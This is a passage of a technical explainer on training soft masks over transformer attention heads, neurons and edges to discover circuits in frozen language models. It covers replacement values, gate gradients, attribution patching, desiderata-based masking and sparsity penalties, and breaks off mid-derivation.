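# Learning soft masks over attention heads and neurons by gradient descent

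## What a soft mask over model components is

A soft mask is a list of trainable numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, one for each part of a neural network. Each gate sets how much of its part's output reaches the rest of the network. At 1 the output passes unchanged, at 0 a substitute replaces it, and in between the network receives a blend of the two. Researchers attach the mask to a trained network, keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust only the gates by gradient descent. If this works, most gates end at 0, a few end at 1, and the network still does the task under study. The parts with gates at 1 are then candidates for the ones the network uses to do the task.

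The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers mostly apply it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Nothing overwrites the stream, so at any depth it is a plain running sum. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer $i$ as

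$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the initial encoding and $y_j$ is what layer $j$ added. After the last layer the network converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Heads can be quite specialised. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found that some heads in translation models gave their largest weight to an adjacent word at least 90% of the time.

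An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It turns the position's vector into a list of intermediate numbers, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and converts the list back into a vector for the stream. Each entry in the list is a neuron. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the usual test model in this field, has 144 heads (twelve in each of twelve layers) and twelve MLP layers, according to *MechRL* (2026).

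A component is any part of the model that a researcher decides to mask. It can be a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron, and some methods mix these levels. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) masks both MLP blocks and the neurons within them, so removing a block also removes its neurons. A component can also be an edge, the connection from one part's output to another part's input. Researchers can treat edges separately because the residual stream is a sum, and each term can be traced to every later part that receives it. Masks over edges show how parts are connected, which masks over heads and layers do not. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that two circuits can contain the same parts but connect them differently. There are many more edges to mask than heads and layers, about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small.

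### Replacing a component in a frozen network

Ablating a component means overwriting its output while the network runs and letting every later component recompute from the altered residual stream. The weights stay the same. If the prediction hardly changes, the network did not need that component for that input, at least while all the others were in place.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three replacements for a component's output used in earlier work: zero, the component's mean output over a dataset, and its output on a different input. They prefer the last because they argue, following Chan and colleagues (2022), that zeros and means push the network into internal states too far from any that real inputs produce.

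One of their examples shows how the third option works. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small completes the year with a number above 17. The corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01, so almost any completion is valid. A researcher runs the corrupted prompt first and records every component's output. Then she runs the original prompt, but replaces the output of every component outside a chosen set with the recorded one. If the network still favours numbers above 17, the information about "17" can only have travelled through the chosen set, because every other component carried "01".

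The chosen set of components or edges is called a circuit, and the researcher proposes that it computes the task. Its faithfulness is how closely the network reproduces its original output when everything outside the circuit is given replacement values. Conmy and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues both measure this with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they give every token the same probability. A mask over heads and layers need not select connected components, even though the word "circuit" suggests wiring. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) explicitly uses the word to mean a selected set of components, which it judges by faithfulness alone.

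### Why the search is hard

Given $n$ components and a behaviour, the task is to find a small subset that preserves the behaviour when the outputs of the other components are replaced. Each component is either in or out, so there are $2^n$ candidate subsets. LLaMA-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,640 heads and MLP layers by the count of Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. That gives $2^{1640}$ subsets, or about $5 \times 10^{493}$. Even if the subset's size is fixed at ten, there are roughly $4 \times 10^{25}$ candidates, and testing a million of them per second would take over a trillion years. In general, the number of subsets grows like $n^S$ when the size limit $S$ is a constant, and exponentially in $n$ when $S$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, according to Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-component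 Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*.

A faster alternative is to ablate components one at a time, which takes 1,640 tests, and keep those with the largest effects. This fails when components interact. Suppose heads A and B both copy the same name to the final position, and either copy is enough. Ablating either head alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the name. Both heads score zero, so the researcher discards them and the behaviour disappears. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the opposite case, in which ablating two components together leaves the output unchanged, but ablating either alone changes it. That would happen if one component added a vector to the residual stream and the other subtracted it.

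Yan and colleagues measured such interactions in GPT-2 Small. They replaced pairs of attention heads on sentences that test for gender stereotypes, then subtracted the sum of the two single effects from the joint effect. The difference would be zero if the heads were independent, but it was positive for some pairs and negative for others. The published plot covers heads from only three of the model's twelve layers, so it shows that interactions exist but not how common they are.

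Soft masks avoid the counting problem by relaxing the in-or-out choice, letting each gate take any value from 0 to 1. A small change in a gate then produces a small change in the network's error, so one backward pass (the calculation used in ordinary training) gives the slope for all $n$ gates at once. Each slope is correct for the current values of all the other gates. In the example of the two copying heads, the slope on A's gate steepens as B's gate closes, which can keep A open. This doesn't guarantee the best subset, because gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and can stop at a poor solution.

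### The procedure and its objective

In outline, nearly every version of the method has the same four steps.

1. Freeze the network's weights, and attach to each component a gate and a replacement value.
2. Run the masked network on examples of the task and update the gates, and nothing else, to lower an objective that combines error on the task with penalties on the mask.
3. Round every gate to 0 or 1, for instance at a threshold of 0.5. The change in task loss at this step is the rounding gap.
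4. Test the rounded mask on examples that played no part in training.

Step 3 matters because a half-open gate doesn't specify whether its component is in the circuit. Fifty gates at 0.4 let through, very roughly, twenty components' worth of output, but rounding at 0.5 deletes all fifty. On step 4, Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier circuit-finding papers scored their circuits on the same examples used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues split their data instead. For one version of a task where the model must name the recipient of a gift, they used 200 examples for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also keeps a separate test set and counts how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on it.

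The objective in step 2 has the general form

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; L_{\text{task}}(m) \;+\; \lambda\, R_{\text{sparse}}(m) \;+\; \mu\, R_{\text{bin}}(m),$$

where $m$ is the soft mask.

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the task loss, which is low when the masked network behaves as the researcher wants. Some researchers train the mask so that the masked network matches the full network's output distribution, including its errors. Others train it so that the masked network gives the correct answer, and then the masked network can outperform the full one because the mask removes components that interfere with that answer. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of the two losses.

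$R_{\text{sparse}}$ is the sparsity penalty, in the simplest case the sum of the gates, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If every gate is 0 or 1, each component kept adds $\lambda$ to the objective, so dropping one lowers the objective exactly when the task loss rises by less than $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ tends to give a smaller and less faithful circuit. No single value of $\lambda$ is correct, so a careful study trains masks at several values and reports the results for all of them.

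$R_{\text{bin}}$ is the binarisation penalty, with weight $\mu$. A common choice is the sum of $m_i(1-m_i)$, which is zero when every gate is 0 or 1 and largest when every gate is one half. Zheng and colleagues include such a term. Davies and colleagues omit it and report that rounding the gates typically changed little, which they attribute to their sparsity penalty. Other methods set $\mu$ to zero and get near-binary gates by making the gates random during training.

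The same method can also be used for the opposite search, to find a small set of components whose replacement changes the behaviour. Davies and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch a variable's value when the model does simple arithmetic on $x$ and $y$. They trained a mask to select components using two kinds of replacement. Replacing the selected components' outputs with those from a prompt with a different $x$ should change the answer to that prompt's answer, while replacing them with outputs from a prompt with a different operation should leave the answer unchanged. Here the penalty counts replaced components, and nearly all gates stay at 1. The ten selected components, whose gates ended at 0, were nine heads and one MLP layer. Yan and colleagues also search for a set to replace, but in their notation a mask value of 1 means "replace", so readers comparing papers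 have to check the convention. The two kinds of search can also give different results for the same network. With the two copying heads A and B, the smallest set that preserves the behaviour contains one of them, and the smallest set whose removal destroys it contains both.

### Explanation rather than compression

Engineers who prune networks to make them faster use almost the same mathematics. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (2017), Louizos, Welling and Kingma trained gates and weights together to reduce computation and improve generalisation. For those purposes, the surviving parts can take over the work of the removed ones without harm, and this may even help. But the result then describes a new network, so it can't explain the original. Voita and colleagues wanted to know which heads mattered, yet they kept training the encoder (the half of a translation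 model that processes the source sentence) along with its gates. They did fix the decoder's weights, so that the decoder could not learn to take over the functions of pruned encoder heads. Freezing every weight extends that precaution to the whole model.

Masking a network also doesn't make it faster. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) needs more GPU memory during training than ordinary pruning because it must store every earlier component's output separately.

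Learning a mask can teach a model a new task even when its weights are frozen, because choosing what to delete is itself a way to fit data. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) cites work by Mallya and colleagues (2018) in which a network trained on ImageNet photographs took on new tasks using only a learned binary mask over its weights. The concern grows with the number of gates. The matrices that Cao and colleagues masked in the language model BERT hold over 42 million weights, and a mask with that many gates can fit a great deal, whereas masking whole attention heads would take only 144 gates. As a check, they ran the same search on copies of BERT with randomly reset weights, where a trustworthy method should do badly.

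### Lineage

In 2017 Louizos and colleagues introduced trainable gates as a differentiable way to penalise the number of non-zero weights in a network (the $L_0$ norm). In 2019 Voita and colleagues applied the gates to whole attention heads instead of single weights. In 2021 Cao and colleagues froze BERT and trained a mask over its weights or neurons, together with a small classifier on top, to see which linguistic properties the model already captured. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues adapted that method to circuits by dropping the classifier and replacing zeros with activations from corrupted prompts. The same year, Davies and colleagues defined the circuit they wanted by the effects of intervening on it. In 2024 Bhaskar and colleagues put the gates on edges and scaled the search to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. In 2025 *Causal Head Gating*, by Nam, Conklin and colleagues, again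 used one gate per head, and fitted the gates under two opposite pressures, towards 1 and towards 0, to separate the heads that matter from those whose gates only drift. Four papers from 2026 use learned masks for other questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* uses them to locate where a model settles between answering and abstaining, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* to find heads that a task doesn't need. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses them to select a fixed number of heads jointly across layers, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* to look for circuits in speech models.

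## How the mask enters the forward pass and gets its gradient

A gate acts on the network through one line of arithmetic. Let $x$ be a component's output and $x_{\text{ref}}$ its replacement value. With the gate at $m$, the rest of the network receives

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{ref}} = x_{\text{ref}} + m\,(x - x_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand form shows that the gate interpolates linearly between the original output and the replacement value. If the replacement value is zero, the gate scales the original output.

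The $x$ here comes from the masked run, not the intact network. If a gate in layer 3 is half closed, a head in layer 7 receives an altered residual stream, so its $x$ changes before its own gate is applied. The replacement value doesn't change this way, because the researcher computes it beforehand or trains it as a constant.

### Where the gate sits

In GPT-2 Small, an attention head's weighted average has 64 numbers per position, and an output matrix turns these into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. The gate is normally applied between the average and the matrix. Since the matrix multiplication is linear, gating the 64 numbers has the same effect as gating the 768. The gate is applied early because standard code joins the averages of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which gives only the sum over heads.

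For a neuron, $x$ is a single number, and the gate usually acts on it after the non-linear function. Placing the gate before the function gives the same result when the gate is 0 or 1 (given the matching replacement value), but not in between. The same gate normally applies at every token position. Davies and colleagues instead replaced each component's output only at the last token, where they expected the variable's value to arrive.

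Edges need more machinery. A gate on a head changes the head's output once, and every later component reads the same altered version. A gate on an edge has to change what one reader receives and leave the other readers alone. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore assemble a separate input for each component $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j<i} \big( m_{ji}\, y_j + (1-m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ (with the initial encoding as $j=0$), $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $m_{ji}$ is the gate on the edge from $j$ to $i$. An ordinary residual stream can't supply this input because it holds only the running total, and no reader can reweight one term of a total. Bhaskar and colleagues replace it with a "disentangled" stream, a list that keeps every earlier output separate.

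This list makes edge masks memory-intensive. By the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it holds 157 vectors per token position (144 heads, twelve MLP layers and the initial encoding), while the ordinary stream holds one. Bhaskar and colleagues scaled to a model with 13 billion parameters by spreading the training over several GPUs. For *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a different edge-mask method on GPT-2 Small and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but it needed too much memory for their models with 2 and 8 billion. Recomputing activations is another option, but it is slow. In *Gradient Descent Over Interpolated Activation Patches for Circuit Discovery*, Taggart trained gates on the 9,504 edges between heads in GPT-2 Small, using roughly one forward pass per layer for every update. Each update took 10 to 30 seconds and about 15 GB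 of memory with eight prompts, and Taggart describes the resulting circuits as not yet competitive.

### What each replacement value tests

Replacing a component's output can hurt the prediction in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information the component carried about the input, while spoofing introduces false information. Suppose a head carries the name "Mary", and a researcher replaces its output with the one from a prompt about Susan. Later layers lose "Mary", but they also receive evidence for "Susan", or a mixture of signals that never occurred together in training. Either effect can cause a large drop in accuracy, but only deletion measures what the component contributed.

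Seen this way, the common replacement values answer different questions.

| Replacement value | Question that closing the gate answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the task need anything this component writes, including the part that is the same for every input? |
| Mean over a dataset | Does it need the part that varies from input to input? |
| Output on a random other input | Does the prediction survive when this component carries information about the wrong input? |
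| Output on a contrasting input | Does the task need the detail in which the two prompts differ? |
| Trained constant | How well can the network do if this component carries no information about the input? |

The trained constant is Li and Janson's own proposal, which they call optimal ablation. They choose the vector

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x;\, a),\; \mathcal{M}(x)\big),$$

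where $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the full model's output, $\mathcal{M}(x; a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. The proof is short. If the replacement is random but independent of $x$, its expected loss is an average of the losses of the individual constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Zero, the mean and a random other input are all independent of $x$ in this sense, so whatever extra damage they do is spoofing.

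Li and Janson found that this extra damage is large when they measured every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the recipient of a gift. For the median component, the trained constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as a random other input, 33.0% as much as the mean and 88.9% as much as a contrasting prompt. The trained constant and the contrasting prompt also ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for the trained constant and zeros. So on this task most of the damage from zeros is disruption, and the damage from a contrasting prompt is close to a measure of lost information.

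Contrasting prompts have drawbacks too. Someone has to write them, usually so that the two prompts match token for token except in a few places, and Li and Janson argue that no suitable pair may exist for broad behaviours. The replacement also depends on the input, so it can leak information that a closed gate should remove. Finally, the choice of pair defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrasting prompt swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name.

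Mueller and colleagues compared replacement values, using gradient estimates to select edges. Their score measures the distance between circuit and model over many circuit sizes, and 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, contrasting prompts scored 0.03, means 0.29 and trained constants 0.30. In the Qwen model, the three scored about the same, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. We can't tell from these scores which value is best, because the benchmark tests every circuit with contrasting prompts, which favors circuits found with them. When Li and Janson tested circuits with the replacement value used to find them, trained constants did better than contrasting prompts, with 32% lower loss at 1,000 edges on IOI. Even so, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the circuit describes the model correctly.

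### The gradient of a gate

To train the gates, the optimiser needs the slope of the task loss $L$ with respect to each one. Take gate $i$ and raise it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ while every other gate stays put. The component's own output $x_i$ doesn't change, because only earlier components affect it. What changes is the blend that later components receive, which moves by $\varepsilon\,(x_i - x_{\text{ref},i})$. The chain rule then gives

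$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = \Big\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i},\; x_i - x_{\text{ref},i} \Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply matching entries and add them up. One gate covers many token positions and many examples, so the full gradient adds these products over positions and averages them over examples.

Suppose a component writes just two numbers. In the masked run it produces $x = (3, 1)$, its replacement value is $x_{\text{ref}} = (1, 2)$, and the backward pass gives $\partial L/\partial x' = (-0.4,\; 0.1)$. The difference $x - x_{\text{ref}}$ is $(2, -1)$, so the slope is

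$$(-0.4)(2) + (0.1)(-1) = -0.9.$$

Opening the gate lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases the gate's value. If the two vectors had been equal, the task gradient on the gate would have been zero whatever the backward pass returned. This happens often with contrasting prompts. A component that doesn't respond to the difference between the prompts gets no task gradient, so only the sparsity penalty acts on its gate, closing it.

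A trained constant gets its gradient from the same backward pass. This gradient is $(1-m_i)\,\partial L/\partial x'_i$, so the constant doesn't change while the gate is fully open and changes fastest when the gate is shut. Li and Janson start each constant at the mean and train it together with the mask. They use one constant per component, even when the gates are on edges.

### The link to attribution patching

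The gate gradient is closely related to an older shortcut. Activation patching, the standard causal test, ablates one component at a time using its output on another prompt, at a cost of one forward pass each. Attribution patching estimates all of those effects at once from a single backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the estimate for an edge with activation $e$ as

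$$\hat{\Delta} = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

When every gate is 1, $x' = x$, every activation has its normal value, and the gate gradient is $(x - x_{\text{ref}})^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial x$, which equals $-\hat{\Delta}$. The sign flips because attribution patching estimates the change in loss when the gate goes from 1 to 0, while the gradient is the rate of change as the gate increases. In the two-number example, if all the other gates are open too, attribution patching estimates that replacing the component raises the loss by 0.9.

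So if a mask starts fully open, the task part of its first step of plain gradient descent is the attribution patching estimate, scaled by the learning rate. The first step matches that estimate less closely with Adam, the optimiser that Davies and colleagues use. Adam divides each gate's gradient by its recent size, so in the first step every gate with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount, and the step keeps only the sign of the estimate.

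The two methods differ after the first step. Attribution patching extrapolates the slope at $m=1$ to $m=0$, which is accurate only if the loss is linear between them. Syed and colleagues tested this on a small model completing Python docstrings. The estimates matched true activation patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggested that they were too large by about a factor of two. For the worst outlier, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value, which amounts to closing one gate, and the loss followed a curve. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

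Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the source of the error. If $\delta$ is the change to the activation, the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to that activation. In three model families, the curvature in $H$, which comes from the whole downstream network, was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own non-linear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). The local curvature is easy to calculate, but it is a poor substitute for the full one. Zhang and Wang's most accurate correction splits the replacement into several small steps and recomputes the derivatives at each.

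Mask training also recomputes the slope as it goes, and it does so with all the other gates partly closed. To second order around the fully open mask,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}(m) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial m_i\, \partial m_j}\,(1 - m_j).$$

The terms with $j \neq i$ are interactions between components. Zhang and Wang leave them out because their method patches components independently, and calculating them all would take a number of extra passes proportional to $n^2$. Gradient descent on the mask includes them in the slope at the current mask without calculating them individually.

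For the two heads A and B that copy the same name, let the loss be $L = (1-m_A)(1-m_B)$, which is zero unless both gates are at least partly closed. The slope of $L$ with respect to $m_A$ is $-(1-m_B)$. When both gates are open, this slope and the corresponding one for B are zero, so attribution patching misses both heads, as does ablating them one at a time. Once the sparsity penalty has lowered $m_B$ to 0.4, the slope for A is $-0.6$. When B is fully closed, the slope is $-1$, and a penalty that adds less than 1 to the loss for keeping A open can't close it.

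According to Taggart, the main possible advantage of training edge gates over attribution patching is that the gradients are taken in the context of the learned circuit. Taggart also reports that dependencies between components caused problems in training. Even in the context of the learned circuit, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the current mask.

### Choosing the task loss

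The gate gradient contains $\partial L/\partial x'$, so the loss determines which components get any signal. Let $\ell$ be the masked network's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities), $q$ its probabilities, $p$ the full model's probabilities, $y$ the correct token and $w$ a wrong one. The vector $e_y$ has a 1 at token $y$ and zeros elsewhere.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient with respect to the logits |
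|---|---|---|
| Next-token likelihood (negative log) | $-\log q_y$ | $q - e_y$ |
| KL divergence to the full model | $\sum_t p_t \log (p_t / q_t)$ | $q - p$ |
| Logit difference (negated) | $\ell_w - \ell_y$ | $e_w - e_y$ |

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 2 and "the" 1, which makes "Mary" 94% likely. A mask changes these logits to 4, 1 and 6. The difference between Mary and John is still 3, so the logit-difference loss does not change, even though the most likely token is now "the". The likelihood loss rises from 0.07 to 2.13, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 1.96.

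The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the logits is always the same size, so it gives a signal even when the model is nearly certain and the likelihood gradient almost vanishes. The logit difference also isolates the choice between two answers from everything else the network does, such as predicting that a name should come next. But a loss based on it has no lower bound, so a mask can keep lowering the loss by pushing the right answer's logit further above the wrong one's than it is in the full model.

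KL divergence needs no labels and has a minimum of zero, reached when the masked model's outputs match the full model's. Syed and colleagues note that KL divergence is at this minimum when nothing is replaced, so every gradient is zero and attribution patching fails. A soft mask that starts with all gates exactly at 1 also has no KL gradient at first, but it can recover because the sparsity penalty moves the gates, and a KL gradient appears once the outputs differ from the full model's.

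The choice between these losses should depend on the study's purpose. Li and Janson measure distance from the full model's predictions rather than the true labels because they want to explain the model. Mueller and colleagues separately score two goals: finding the components that help performance, and finding those with any strong effect, helpful or harmful. They concede that no metric is perfect.

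Some studies design a loss for their own question. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that make a model echo statements from its prompt. It puts a gate on every head, with zero as the replacement value. Its loss compares the average log-likelihoods, under the same prompt, of the statement's text and of the answer the model gives without the statement. Another term discourages switching off many heads.

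### Desiderata-based component masking

The methods so far train the mask so that the masked network behaves like the full one or gets the answer right. Davies and colleagues instead specify how the output should change when certain components receive activations from another prompt. They use triples of an original prompt $o$, an alternate prompt $a$ and a target output $t$. If the right components take their activations from $a$ while the network processes $o$, the output should be $t$. The target can be the original's answer, the alternate's answer or something else. A set of triples that expresses one property is called a desideratum, and the training loss is the sum of the desiderata's average losses.

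Two desiderata were written to find the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of $x$ in simple arithmetic. For example, the original prompt might set $x = 52$ and $y = 30$ and ask for $x + y$, which is 82.

- *Value dependence.* The alternate prompt sets $x = 15$, with the answer 45. After replacement, the network should answer 45.
- *Operation invariance.* The alternate prompt keeps both values but asks for $x - y$, with the answer 22. After replacement, the network should still answer 82.

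A head that copies $x$ passes both tests, because it outputs 15 in the value dependence test and still outputs 52 in the operation invariance test. A late MLP layer that writes the finished answer passes value dependence, because it outputs 45, but fails operation invariance, because its output changes to 22.

Each head and MLP layer has a gate, and the replacement value is the component's output on the alternate prompt. The task loss is the difference between the logits of the two answers. Training raises the alternate answer's logit relative to the original's on value-dependence triples and does the reverse on operation-invariance triples, alternating between the two kinds to save memory. There are 90 training and 90 test examples. Davies and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, clamp the gates between 0 and 1 during training, and round them at the end. The $\ell_{0.5}$ sparsity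 penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.03$.

Here the researcher replaces the activations of only a small set of components, so the network runs almost normally. In contrast, a circuit search that preserves behaviour has to do so with most of the network's components replaced.

The accuracies below are measured on the test examples. An answer counts as correct if its first digit matches that of the alternate prompt's answer for value dependence, or that of the original prompt's answer for operation invariance.

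| Components replaced | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| 10, trained on value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| 10, trained on both | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

A mask trained for value dependence alone scores higher on that test than one trained for both desiderata (93% against 84%), but much lower on operation invariance (11% against 82%). It selects ten MLP layers (layer 18 and nine from layer 27 upwards), the kind of components that would write a finished answer. The mask trained for both desiderata selects nine heads in layers 11 to 19, plus MLP 27, which is in both sets. A researcher who had used only value dependence would have had an accurate mask for the wrong mechanism, and the training loss would not have shown the problem.

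The multiplication columns are the best evidence that the ten components fetch values, because training included only addition and subtraction. The test set is small, though, and Davies and colleagues chose about ten components after checking held-out accuracy at several values of $\lambda$, so the reported figures may make the result look slightly better than it is. They also hadn't yet compared the method with others. None of these limitations casts doubt on the gap between 11% and 82%.

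### Later uses of the method

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied the method, under the name desiderata-based component masking (DCM), to entity tracking, where a model must keep track of facts about the things in a text. According to the paper, DCM's advantages over activation patching are that it needs far less computation and finds components that produce the output together.

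Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, ran into this limit of patching one head at a time. They were looking for the heads that Llama-70B uses to pick out items of a given kind from a list, such as the fruit. Patching one head often didn't change the answer, because other heads compensated. So they trained a mask over all heads jointly, on 1,024 examples, and applied it to each head's query, the vector that determines which earlier positions the head attends to. In their notation, a mask value of 1 means the head's query is replaced with its query from a prompt that makes a different request, such as finding a vehicle. The network should then pick the vehicle from the original list.

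The mask selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total. Replacing their queries made the model choose the intended item in 86.3% of 512 test cases, while replacing the queries of 79 random heads never did. The same heads transferred well to finding people by profession (83.6%) but not to finding words that rhyme (4.1%), which suggests that they handle requests about meaning.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then tested the heads by blocking them from reading the list. Accuracy on the original task fell from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking random heads left it at 99.6%. This second test is useful because a sparse mask can always select some heads, whether or not the model depends on them. For checking whether a list contains a matching item, mask training returned 21 heads, but blocking them left accuracy at 98.6%. For counting, it returned 64 heads, and accuracy was still 89.8% when they were blocked.

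Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, changed what the gates act on. They studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what a character in a story believes, and they wanted to find directions within the residual stream instead of whole heads. They collected the stream's vectors from 500 samples, used singular value decomposition to extract a set of perpendicular directions $V$, and gave each direction a gate. The selected directions define a projection $W$, and the intervention is

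$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\, h_o,$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original story and $h_c$ from a counterfactual one. Only the part of the vector that lies along the selected directions changes.

The loss is the negative logit of the predicted answer plus $\lambda \sum m_i$. A single logit is a risky target, since raising every logit by the same amount lowers this loss without changing any probability. The projection is $W = V_m V_m^{\top}$, where $V_m$ is $V$ with each direction multiplied by its gate, so each gate enters squared. A gate at 0.5 therefore transfers only a quarter of the component along its direction, and a gate at exactly 0 gets no task gradient and can't reopen.

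The mask was trained for 20 updates, in one pass over 80 examples in batches of four, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam rarely moves a parameter much further than the learning rate in one update, so a gate could move only about 0.2 in total, and training could change the rounded values only of gates that started near 0.5. Even so, from layer 56 onwards, replacing only the selected directions at the last token changed the answer as predicted in all 80 test cases, as did replacing the whole vector. Prakash and colleagues later found signs of the same mechanism in a second dataset of stories, but in different directions, so a mask trained on one dataset may not locate the mechanism in another.

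Mueller and colleagues include the method in their benchmark as a standard way to select features that carry a given variable. They compare it with distributed alignment search, which learns new directions instead of choosing among existing ones. They tested both on the variable that holds the answer to multiple-choice science questions in Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over layers, masking plain vector entries produced the predicted output 82% of the time, and alignment search 88%. But at the best layer, masking reached 99% and alignment search 94%.

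*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also trains a mask to change behaviour, though it doesn't call the method DCM, and tests the mask in both directions. Its models report the position of a signal injected into their activations, or answer "none". The mask selects 2.8% to 4.2% of the heads, depending on the model. On held-out trials in all three models, patching those heads made position reports more frequent in runs without a signal and "none" more frequent in runs with one.

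## Penalties that make the mask sparse

The task loss alone does little to close gates, since keeping every component already reproduces the full model. The sparsity penalty pushes gates closed, and its formula determines how hard it pushes on a gate that is almost fully open, half closed or almost shut.

### Counting the kept components

The natural thing to charge for is the number of components kept,

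$$R_{\text{count}}(m) = \sum_i [\,m_i > 0\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A gate at 0.01 then costs as much as a gate at 1, so closing a gate partway saves nothing. Voita and colleagues wanted this penalty because they aimed to switch weak heads off completely instead of turning them down. But gradient descent can't use it directly. Lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and at $m_i = 0$ the count jumps and has no gradient at all. Random gates get around this, because the expected count changes smoothly. The other penalties in common use replace the count with a function that has a slope.

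| Penalty | Charge per gate | Slope in $m$ near 0 | Slope in $m$ near 1 | Slope in the gate logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | $\lambda$ if $m > 0$ | 0, with a jump at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | $\lambda m$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda m(1-m)$ |
| $\ell_{0.5}$ | $\lambda\sqrt{m}$ | unbounded | $\lambda/2$ | $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sqrt{m}\,(1-m)$ |
| Linear in the logit | $\lambda \log\frac{m}{1-m}$ | unbounded | unbounded | $\lambda$ |

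The last column applies when the gate is a sigmoid of a trainable logit (at temperature 1), and the two columns before it apply when the optimiser changes the gate directly.

### L1 on the gate values

The L1 penalty is the sum of the gates. When every gate is 0 or 1, this sum equals the number of nonzero gates. For gates between 0 and 1, the penalty contributes the same gradient $\lambda$ whatever the gate's value, so gradient descent pushes them all down equally.

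A single gate shows what this does. Suppose the task loss is $a(1-m)^2$, so that removing the component costs $a$, and the penalty is $\lambda m$, so that keeping it costs $\lambda$. The right choice is to remove the component when $\lambda > a$. Gradient descent minimises

$$a(1-m)^2 + \lambda m,$$

whose derivative is zero at

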